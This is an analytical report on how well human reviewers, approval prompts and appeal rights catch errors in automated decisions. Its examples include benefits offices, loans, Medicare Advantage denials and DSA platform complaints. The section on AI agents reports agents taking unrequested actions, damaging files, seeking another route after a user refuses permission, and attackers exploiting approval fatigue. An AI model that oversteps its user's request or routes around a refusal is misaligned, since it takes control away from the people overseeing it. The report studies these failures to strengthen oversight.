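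A second reviewer can check the first one's decision or assess the case without knowing it. The result depends heavily on whether one reviewer can overturn the software alone or both must agree. Suppose the office has two reviewers who work independently, and each corrects 30% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions. If either can do so alone, they fix 255 errors but create 376, leaving 121 more than before. If both must agree, they fix only 45 but create about 4, leaving 41 fewer. The review is then mildly useful instead of harmful, but 91% of the original errors remain. In practice, the same misleading output may influence both reviewers, making them share mistakes more often than this calculation assumes.

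### Sending doubtful cases to people

Reviewers can do more good if they mainly see cases the system is likely to get wrong. Suppose the benefits software flags 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. Reviewers who correct 30% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct decisions would fix 90 errors and introduce 14. That leaves 76 fewer errors for a tenth of the work. If the same reviewers checked every decision, they would add 40 errors overall. However, the 200 errors the software didn't flag would reach applicants unreviewed.

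As with hedges and abstention, sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer works only if the software can identify them. Yorke tested a rule that would send a reviewer any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of the answers. The unflagged answers were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all answers, which implies that more than half of the flagged answers were wrong. But when the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the unflagged answers were hardly more accurate than the full set. Across the eight set-ups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41%.

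This may be partly because the software could read the score before the model gave its final answer. The experiment also used only one model and no human reviewers. Even so, it shows how someone could almost eliminate human review by rewriting a prompt, without changing the review rule.

Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of unflagged cases. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is higher or the system's output is less certain. It warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, so a reviewer may discover a wrongly stopped benefit only after the recipient has missed a rent payment.

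### Planted errors and audits of agreement

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real bomb, just as people who review a very accurate system rarely see an error. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide faster that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms. If reviewers of AI behave the same way, both *c* and *f* will fall as the system improves, so an office can't assume that figures measured on an older version still hold.

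Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners at once whether they spotted the threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and measures their performance.

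A benefits office could plant wrong recommendations in the same way, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone. If its reviewers caught 15 of 50 planted errors, its best estimate of *c* would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44%. The estimate applies only to the kind of error planted, so planting obvious mistakes would make it too high for errors in general. Planting errors could also make reviewers more suspicious of correct outputs, so the office would have to measure *f* as well, using cases whose right answer it knows.

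*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that people detected no more targets with planted cases than when two people screened each image. Planted errors may therefore be more useful for measuring how well review works than for improving it.

Auditors also need to check cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. In the original example with *f* at 1%, reviewers override 245 decisions and agree with 9,755. All 350 missed errors are among the agreements, so an auditor who reads only the overrides will find none of them. A random sample of 500 agreements would contain about 18 of these errors. With *f* at 2%, overrides rise to 340, which would make the reviewers seem more engaged even though the results get worse.

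An external audit cited by the EDPS found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Checking whether the officers were right to do so would require comparing a sample of those cases with independent evidence.

Some errors are visible only across many cases, so Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects single outputs from those who monitor the system over weeks and those who enforce legal requirements. An analyst with a month of data might notice that the software refuses applicants from one district too often.

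### Designing for reviewers who may fail

The EDPS presents a proposal by Johann Laux, a researcher at the University of Oxford, for "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from democratic theory, in which institutions earn trust because their design allows for officials who are biased, mistaken or self-interested. Laux applies this to the people who oversee automated systems, in six principles:

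1. Organisations justify in detail why they need the system and what they expect from it.
2. Auditors and other overseers serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't become too close to the organisation.
3. Several people or bodies take part in oversight decisions.
4. Each overseeing institution has a narrow mandate, so that none can monopolise decisions.
5. People can challenge the institutions in court.
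6. Organisations disclose how oversight works, whether it is genuine or symbolic, and how well it performed in tests.

These principles can conflict, since an auditor who leaves after two years takes valuable experience with them. They also don't specify how many errors reviewers must catch. But publishing test results would let outsiders judge whether reviewers catch enough, and an organisation whose review exists in name only would have little to publish.

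Green wants most of the scrutiny to happen before a government agency adopts a system. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would rule out some uses, including police face recognition, however accurate the software is. For other uses, approval would depend on how much the decision calls for human discretion and whether rigorous tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy.

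| | Trustworthy algorithm | Untrustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for discretion | Mainly the algorithm decides | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |
| Great need for discretion | Mainly people decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency intends people to work with the algorithm, it would also have to show that they can. It would run quick experiments with lay people, then test the people who will do the job, and keep monitoring them after adoption. It would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

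Under this proposal, the benefits office would have to estimate *c* and *f* before relying on review, rather than finding out afterwards that its staff were adding errors. The estimates might be too favourable, because people in an experiment don't face the workloads and targets that undermined review in Poland and Australia. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer to count errors against. These are reasons to keep monitoring after adoption, but they don't justify skipping the tests.

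Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before adoption. Official guidance has since moved somewhat towards such testing. Yorke analysed 37 British and EU documents that were current in October 2026 and found that both sets call for testing and human oversight. One British framework recommends testing whether non-technical users can spot an AI's false statements. But the documents leave most choices of measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies, which can therefore choose tests that are easy to pass.

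### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents often ask for permission before they send an email, delete a file or run a command. The person who answers is acting as a reviewer, but usually has no training or time set aside for it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action. Another had an AI model review the actions. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

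About 40% of the unrequested actions went ahead when people judged each one, compared with 46% with the AI reviewer and 60% under people's own rules. Those who wrote rules had mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they often said yes, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not explain why this group approved more.

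Even the best result is poor given the favourable conditions. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts. The research on rare targets suggests that people will miss a larger share of unrequested actions if an agent asks hundreds of times and rarely oversteps.

Many users stop answering approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt left out information users needed. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. The reports cover only cases where files were damaged, so they don't show how often automatic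 approval leads to damage.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to provoke it deliberately. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, based on a model rather than a study of people, that more prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose 10 of an agent's 500 actions are dangerous. A tired user who sees all 500 prompts and stops 20% of the dangerous actions prevents two. If the software shows only the 50 actions rated riskiest, seven of which are dangerous, and the user stops 60% of those seven, the user prevents about four.

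An action may also look harmless when it is part of a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside it. For example, an agent may have good reasons to read a customer list and to email a supplier, but doing one after the other could send the list to the supplier. A useful prompt would therefore show what the agent has already done and where the data is going. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts also show whether the user can undo an action. It adds that agents look for another route when a user refuses permission, so one refusal may not prevent the outcome.

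Experienced users combine prompts with other kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it had passed its tests. Anthropic's usage data, cited in the Singapore document, suggests that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. This may be a better use of their attention, but the data doesn't show whether they prevent more mistakes.

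Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long-term use of agents erodes the skills and attention that supervision requires. They want developers to build in pauses at important points, and employers to rotate supervisors and give them practice in doing the work themselves. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test these remedies on agents.

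For now, the safest approach is probably to rely less on the user's approval. The software can block actions the user would never want and let the agent carry out actions that are easy to undo. It can ask for approval only when an action is consequential and hard to reverse, such as a large payment, and show the amount and recipient next to the user's original request.

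## What makes a decision contestable

When human review misses an error, the person affected may still be able to have it corrected. In the earlier example, a bank's software confused a loan applicant with someone of the same name. Nobody at the bank noticed that the unpaid debts on her file belonged to the other person, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant knows she has no debts, so she could spot the mistake immediately, but only if the bank tells her enough about its decision. The bank must also give her someone to report the mistake to.

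### One refused loan

To contest a refusal, a loan applicant needs to know that software played a part in it. If the bank tells her only that it has decided not to lend, she may assume that an employee read her file and found her income too low. She also needs reasons specific to her case. "Insufficient creditworthiness" fits almost any refusal, but if the bank cites "two unpaid debts totalling €4,000" and she has no such debts, she can identify the error.

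To prove that the debts aren't hers, she has to see the data. The record might show that the debtor has a different address and date of birth. Without that record, she can only deny the debts, and the bank has little reason to believe her over its database. She also needs a way to object. If the form costs money, exists in only one language or expires after a week, some people with good cases won't be able to use it.

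The person reviewing an objection must be independent of the first result and able to change it. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, an employee who reruns it on the same record will get the same refusal. If the reviewer agrees with her objection, the bank must remedy the refusal by reconsidering the loan before someone else buys the flat she wants.

The last step is to correct the system. Suppose the same matching rule has confused 200 people with their namesakes, and ten of them appeal and win. The other 190 still have no loan, and the ten may have the same trouble at the next lender.

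Each step depends on the earlier ones, so moderate failure rates compound. If each of the first six steps worked for 80% of the people who reached it, only about 26 of every 100 wrongly refused applicants would get their loan. None would get it without a channel for contesting the refusal, however good the reasons were.

Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, describe a similar sequence by Lyons and colleagues, in which an organisation must also settle in advance what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. Hirsbrunner and colleagues add that the operator should have to show that the decision was fair. This matters for the loan applicant, who would struggle to prove that they do not owe money.

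### Rules, standards and grounds

Lawmakers can turn these steps into rights in different ways. As Hirsbrunner and colleagues report, the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban distinguish four types of right to contest AI decisions. A contestation rule fixes details such as deadlines in advance, while a contestation standard states the right and leaves the details to others. Either can cover only the process or also give people substantive grounds for a challenge. Applied to the loan, the four types might look like this:

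| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The bank must answer an objection within 30 days | The bank must answer within 30 days and withdraw any refusal based on someone else's debts |
| Standard | The applicant may contest the refusal | The applicant may contest a refusal based on inaccurate data |

A standard can adapt to very different decisions, but it often lets the bank design the procedure for complaints against itself. A rule is easier to enforce, though a bank can meet a 30-day deadline by sending everyone the same rejection. Stated grounds for a challenge help because they give the reviewer something to decide. The GDPR's right to contest certain automated decisions is close to a standard without grounds, since Article 22 doesn't specify how a challenge should proceed or when it should succeed.

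### The right to an explanation in the EU

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019.

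That ruling became final, but the agency gave CK no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. Yet the score the agency had disclosed showed that CK had very good credit, which does little to explain why anyone would doubt her ability to pay €10 a month. CK had a channel for complaint and a ruling in her favour from an independent court, but she still lacked reasons she could use to contest the decision.

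CK went back to court, where an expert said the agency should disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her and other people's scores for comparison. In February 2025 the CJEU held instead that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it had shown CK.

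Such an explanation does not always help someone challenge a decision. Telling the loan applicant that she would have qualified with €200 more income a month might help her next time, but it would not reveal the mix-up. Telling her that she would have qualified without the two debts would show her the error. She would also need the underlying data, which the GDPR lets her obtain separately.

The judgment also limits the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers information secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court does not decide the dispute itself. More than five years after winning, CK still had to wait for the Viennese court to apply the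 ruling.

These GDPR rights to an explanation depend on the decision counting as automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. It gives people significantly affected by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it creates no new way to challenge the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right.

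It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the EU postponed, so formally it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. A claimant probably can't rely on Article 86 before then.

### Colorado and California

Colorado has written more of the steps into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces a 2024 act on high-risk AI, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, hiring, housing and public benefits. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the new act.

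The Colorado law applies whenever an automated output materially influences a decision, so applicants keep their rights even if an employee makes the final choice. The lender must disclose that it uses such technology, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must describe the technology's role in plain language and explain how to get more information, correct inaccurate data and request human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

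This definition of human review is stricter than many existing practices, but lenders must offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender could argue that reviewing a refusal of a very small loan costs more than the loan would earn. The right to correction also excludes scores and predictions. The applicant could have the namesake's debts removed, but the law does not expressly require the lender to recalculate her score. If the lender withholds a trade secret, it must tell her so, but unlike the CJEU, the law does not require it to show the secret to a court or regulator.

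She also cannot sue under the new law, which only the attorney general can enforce. If a violation can be fixed, the company usually gets 60 days to do so first. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need two fifths of a full-time employee.

The statute also does not expressly require the lender to say why it refused the loan. Draft rules from August 2026 would require companies to give specific principal reasons and disclose the data, inferences, scores or missing information behind them, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) warns that employers could not use a tool whose vendor can't supply such reasons for individual outputs. The draft also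 emphasises that the review must be independent, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

The rules on automated decisions in California's privacy regulations bind businesses from the same day. A business must notify people before it uses automated technology for a significant decision, and people have the right to opt out and to learn how the system reached its result. A business can refuse opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they leave out many systems that merely advise.

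Colorado's law also covers data that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026). California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the state's rules may not apply to a refused bank loan.

| Step | GDPR, for automated decisions | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Required | Required, but a public notice is enough |
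| Specific reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied | The technology's role; the draft rules add principal reasons |
| Data | Access and correction | Access and correction, except for scores and predictions |
| Independent reviewer | Human intervention, without a detailed definition | A trained reviewer with authority, where commercially reasonable |
| Remedy | Complaint to an authority, or court action | Reconsideration where commercially reasonable, but no lawsuit under this law |
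| Similar cases | No specific duty in the right to contest | No specific duty in the right to review |

Neither right makes the lender look for other people with the same problem after a successful challenge.

### Contestability by design

A system's design limits what an appeal can achieve. If the credit agency keeps no record of which data produced a score, even a sympathetic reviewer can't reconstruct the error. In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada proposed "contestability by design". He argued that a system should give users and third parties an effective way to obtain human intervention, and that people should be able to challenge its assumptions and design choices before it makes any decisions. Someone might then have objected to matching debtors by name while the rule was still easy to change.

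*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into a framework based on a systematic review of research from 2016 to 2021. The framework has five system features, shown here with examples from the loan case.

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second system outside the bank checks refusals, and a person looks at any disagreement |
| Interactive control | An employee can correct a result, or the applicant can add missing information |
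| Explanations | The bank explains why it refused the loan and why that reason justifies a refusal |
| Requests for human review | The applicant, or someone acting for her, asks a person to reconsider |
| Tools for scrutiny | Outsiders can examine how the system was built and how well it performs |

The framework also has six development practices:

1. Before building the system, developers assess possible harms and make contestability a condition for accepting it.
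2. Affected people debate the choice of data and models with the developers. Alfrink and colleagues call this an agonistic approach, because it treats disagreement as a normal part of design.
3. Developers test the system and gather feedback while there is still time to change it.
4. After launch, operators monitor the results and use appeals to find faults.
5. Operators teach users what the system can and cannot do.
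6. Regulators, civil society groups or other outsiders supervise the whole process.

The fourth practice covers using successful appeals to find other people affected by the same error, a step that the laws largely leave out. If the bank logs each successful appeal with its cause, three namesake cases in a month might prompt someone to search for the other 197. Alfrink and colleagues also suggest publicising appeals, so that people can compare their treatment and act together.

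Unless people get help, an appeal process puts most of the work on those the error has already harmed. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, found in interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals that people's capacity to contest decisions depended on officials and third parties. A right that applicants must exercise alone and in writing will therefore protect some people much better than others.

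People may also want to object to the use of the system itself. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that explanations should cover why an organisation developed and deployed a system, as well as how the system reached a particular result. This would let a claimant argue, for example, that a score designed to predict missed credit card payments is a poor basis for refusing a phone contract.

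The framework collects recommendations from earlier work, and its creators present it as a starting point for testing. It doesn't show which features correct the most errors or how much each feature costs. Its creators also warn that one-off consultation can become "participation theater", in which people state their views but change nothing.

### A score for contestability

In Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, the aim is to turn such lists into a formal definition and a number. Their definition combines three terms:

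Contestability = α × explanation level + β × system level + γ × lowest success rate of any stakeholder

The Greek letters are weights. The first term measures whether everyone can act on the explanations they receive, given their abilities. The second measures whether a challenge can correct a decision or change the system. The third is the lowest success rate of any stakeholder, so a bank could not offset hopeless appeals by some applicants with easy appeals by others.

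As written, the second term is weaker than it seems, because it requires only that for each person there is some case in which a challenge would succeed, even if that is not the person's actual case.

Organisations calculate the Contestability Assessment Score as a weighted sum of eight properties, which they rate with a questionnaire. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not include the success rate. Moreira and colleagues apply it to several systems, including one that helps radiologists read chest X-rays and one that decides on loans.

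| Property | Weight | X-ray system | Loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 0.072 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
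| Sum | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.513 |

The paper gives the loan system 0.44, but its components add up to 0.513. The X-ray system scores higher than both figures, even though patients cannot challenge its results and loan applicants can appeal. The loan system also gets full marks for safeguards despite having no guarantee against retaliation, which that property is supposed to include.

A more extreme case shows the problem with adding up the properties. A benefits office could have a fully explainable model, complete logs, strong safeguards, external audits, perfect ratings for its explanations and regular updates based on staff feedback, yet accept no appeals. It would score zero for openness and ease of contestation, but 0.81 overall.

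Moreira and colleagues give explainability the most weight partly because other properties depend on it. But if a challenge needs several things at once, the score should fall to zero or close to it when one is missing, and a weighted sum can't do that. The score also gives little weight to several things that matter to a claimant. Publishing statistics on past challenges adds 0.007, even if the published success rate is zero. The questionnaire has no item for whether the person hearing an appeal is independent of the original decision.

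The questionnaire can still help a designer notice that a form is available only in English or that nobody has set a deadline, but its score is a poor measure of a claimant's chances of getting a wrong decision corrected. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and they do not test whether systems with higher scores correct more errors. A more useful measure would report the share of wrong decisions that the organisation corrects, how long this takes, and how the results differ between groups.

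### Does an appeal make a decision seem fairer?

Researchers have mostly studied whether people see contestable decisions as fairer. In an online experiment about loan approval, Yurrita Semperena found that explanations and appeal mechanisms made participants see the information and the procedure as fairer. The experiment provided no evidence that human oversight did so. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests, based on a result of this kind, that merely having human oversight may not be enough.

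A later study in the same thesis did find that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. Perceptions depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. People may reasonably care more about who the human is and what that person can do than about whether a human is involved.

These experiments measure perceptions, so they cannot show whether an appeal would have corrected a mistake. This raises the serious objection that an appeal channel can itself create unwarranted trust. Suppose one bank's appeals correct 60% of wrongful refusals and another's correct 2%. If both banks' letters mention a right to appeal, applicants who know nothing else have no reason to consider one fairer than the other. The second bank gains trust from a procedure that hardly ever helps, which is a form of trust manipulation. People who think the process is fair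 might also be less inclined to appeal, and the bank could then cite the small number of appeals as evidence that its decisions are good.

Perceived fairness still has value despite this objection. Some people value being heard even when they lose, and Alfrink and colleagues cite an argument that giving people a voice matters especially to those with little power. But a person's chance of being believed differs greatly between the banks in this example, even though they offer the same opportunity to speak.

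An auditor could tell the two banks apart by planting errors, as in the tests of human reviewers. With each bank's agreement, the auditor would contest some refusals based on planted errors and some that the bank's own criteria justified, then record how many of each kind the bank reversed and how long it took. Including justified refusals would reveal a bank that reversed every refusal people contested.

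## What appeals have corrected

Few organisations test their appeals processes by planting errors, so the public evidence is mainly counts of how many people contested a decision and how many of them won, both of which are easy to misread.

### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests for treatment. Patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80 of those. If the reversals were right, at least 80 refusals, or 8%, were wrong. If the insurer was also right to uphold the other 20, at least 20 refusals were correct. Nobody has looked at the remaining 900, so the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 8% to 98%. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed, the limits are

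a × r ≤ share of refusals that were wrong ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

The true share is probably well below the upper limit, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But many people with strong cases are too ill or too busy to appeal, or don't know that they can. When few people appeal and most of them win, many others may have won too if they had appealed.

In a 2023 lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that an algorithm for predicting how long patients need nursing care was wrong 90% of the time, based on their claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth disputes the claims. Even if both figures are right, the appeals prove errors in only about 0.18% of denials. The reversal rate does not establish the error rate for all denials, which could be 90% or 5%.

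### Denials in Medicare Advantage

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, a version of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. These insurers require advance approval for many treatments, and some use AI to review the requests. In 2024, they fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

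That amounts to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with another 3.6 million denials that nobody re-examined. If the reversals were right, at least 9% of all denials were wrong. The total number of wrong denials depends mostly on those that were never appealed.

| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Resulting share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
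| 20% | 27% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% |

The trend is some evidence of which row is realistic. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the reversal rate stayed above 80% every year. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have succeeded less often. This suggests that many good cases still go unappealed, although the mix of patients and treatments also changed.

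It is unclear which denials should count as wrong. KFF points out that some first requests may have lacked the necessary paperwork, in which case the insurer's refusal was reasonable given the file it had, even though the patient was entitled to the treatment. Either way, the patient may have had to wait for care, which a successful appeal can't undo.

Reversal rates are hard to compare between insurers. Kaiser reversed 51% of its appealed denials, the lowest share, while Centene reversed 95.5%. But people appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials, so we can infer almost nothing about the rest from them. A low reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were good or that the people hearing appeals were reluctant to change them. Success rates also vary by type of care. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, 63.9% of appeals about medical equipment succeeded in 2022, compared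 with 22.2% of those about certain hospital outpatient services.

None of these figures separates denials that involved AI from those that did not, so they can't show whether software has made denials more or less accurate. The government is running a pilot this year to collect data for each plan and service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove their post or suspend their account. Software makes many of these decisions. Users first complain to the platform itself. In the law's first two years, they contested 165 million decisions this way and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

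The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tabulation of the largest platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, of which platforms reversed 39.1% at least partly. The differences between services are enormous:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
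| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". But the rate is a poor measure of error because it covers only contested decisions and services define complaints differently. A shop that removes product listings until sellers send missing documents will reverse most of its decisions, even if each one was justified at the time. YouTube's low rate could mean that it moderates accurately, that it receives many unfounded complaints, or that it rarely admits mistakes.

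### When an outside body decides

Users can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, but very few do. The same platform reports show 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

Users won 88% of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, decided in the year to March 2026, but much of that rate probably reflects missing evidence. The body asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide in the user's favour by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received no content in 7,378 cases and decided them by default. Where it did look at the content, it decided against platforms in 1,714 cases and for them in 1,193, so users won 59%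 of those cases.

A default decision gives no information about whether the platform was originally right. If all the reviewed cases were decided correctly, the platforms were wrong in at least 17% of the disputes and at most 88%. The reviewed cases also differed by type:

| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
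| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content that stayed online | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People with suspended accounts brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, the largest group, but the Centre could examine hardly any of them. These users may win by default without getting their accounts back.

The pattern is similar at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 84.4% of its concluded cases went against the platform, but the share was only 72.1% among cases in which it reviewed the substance. Two of them work for User Rights, so they have an interest in presenting the system as useful, though they are frank that platforms do not always follow its recommendations. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the recommendation in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.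 Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and in fewer than 7% at Meta.

Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society organisations, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In a separate case, someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's own rules, but it was still online in mid-April 2026. A reversal is therefore poor evidence of correction unless someone checks whether the platform carried it out.

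Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives newer figures of 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and a 74% reversal rate where the Centre could review the content. These figures may reflect a change in the mix of disputes rather than worse moderation. Fraud and scams had become the most common subject of eligible disputes by then, and in the previous report the Centre had decided 80% of a small number of such cases against the platform. Platforms also still withhold evidence. The Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

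The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared externally for the European Commission and published in November, also concluded that the system works but depends on cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies. On 4 December the Commission invited public comments for an evaluation of the DSA that will cover both internal complaints and out-of-court disputes (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

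### Errors that affected whole groups

In three well-known cases, individual appeals did not stop a rule that was wrong for thousands of people.

Australia's Robodebt scheme took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months unemployed and on benefits. The system treated her as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. She then had to disprove the resulting debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

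The full scheme started in July 2016. By March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had ruled that a debt calculated by such averaging had no legal basis, and he repeated this in later cases. The department neither challenged these rulings nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. The national ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and criticised its administration but did not settle whether it was lawful.

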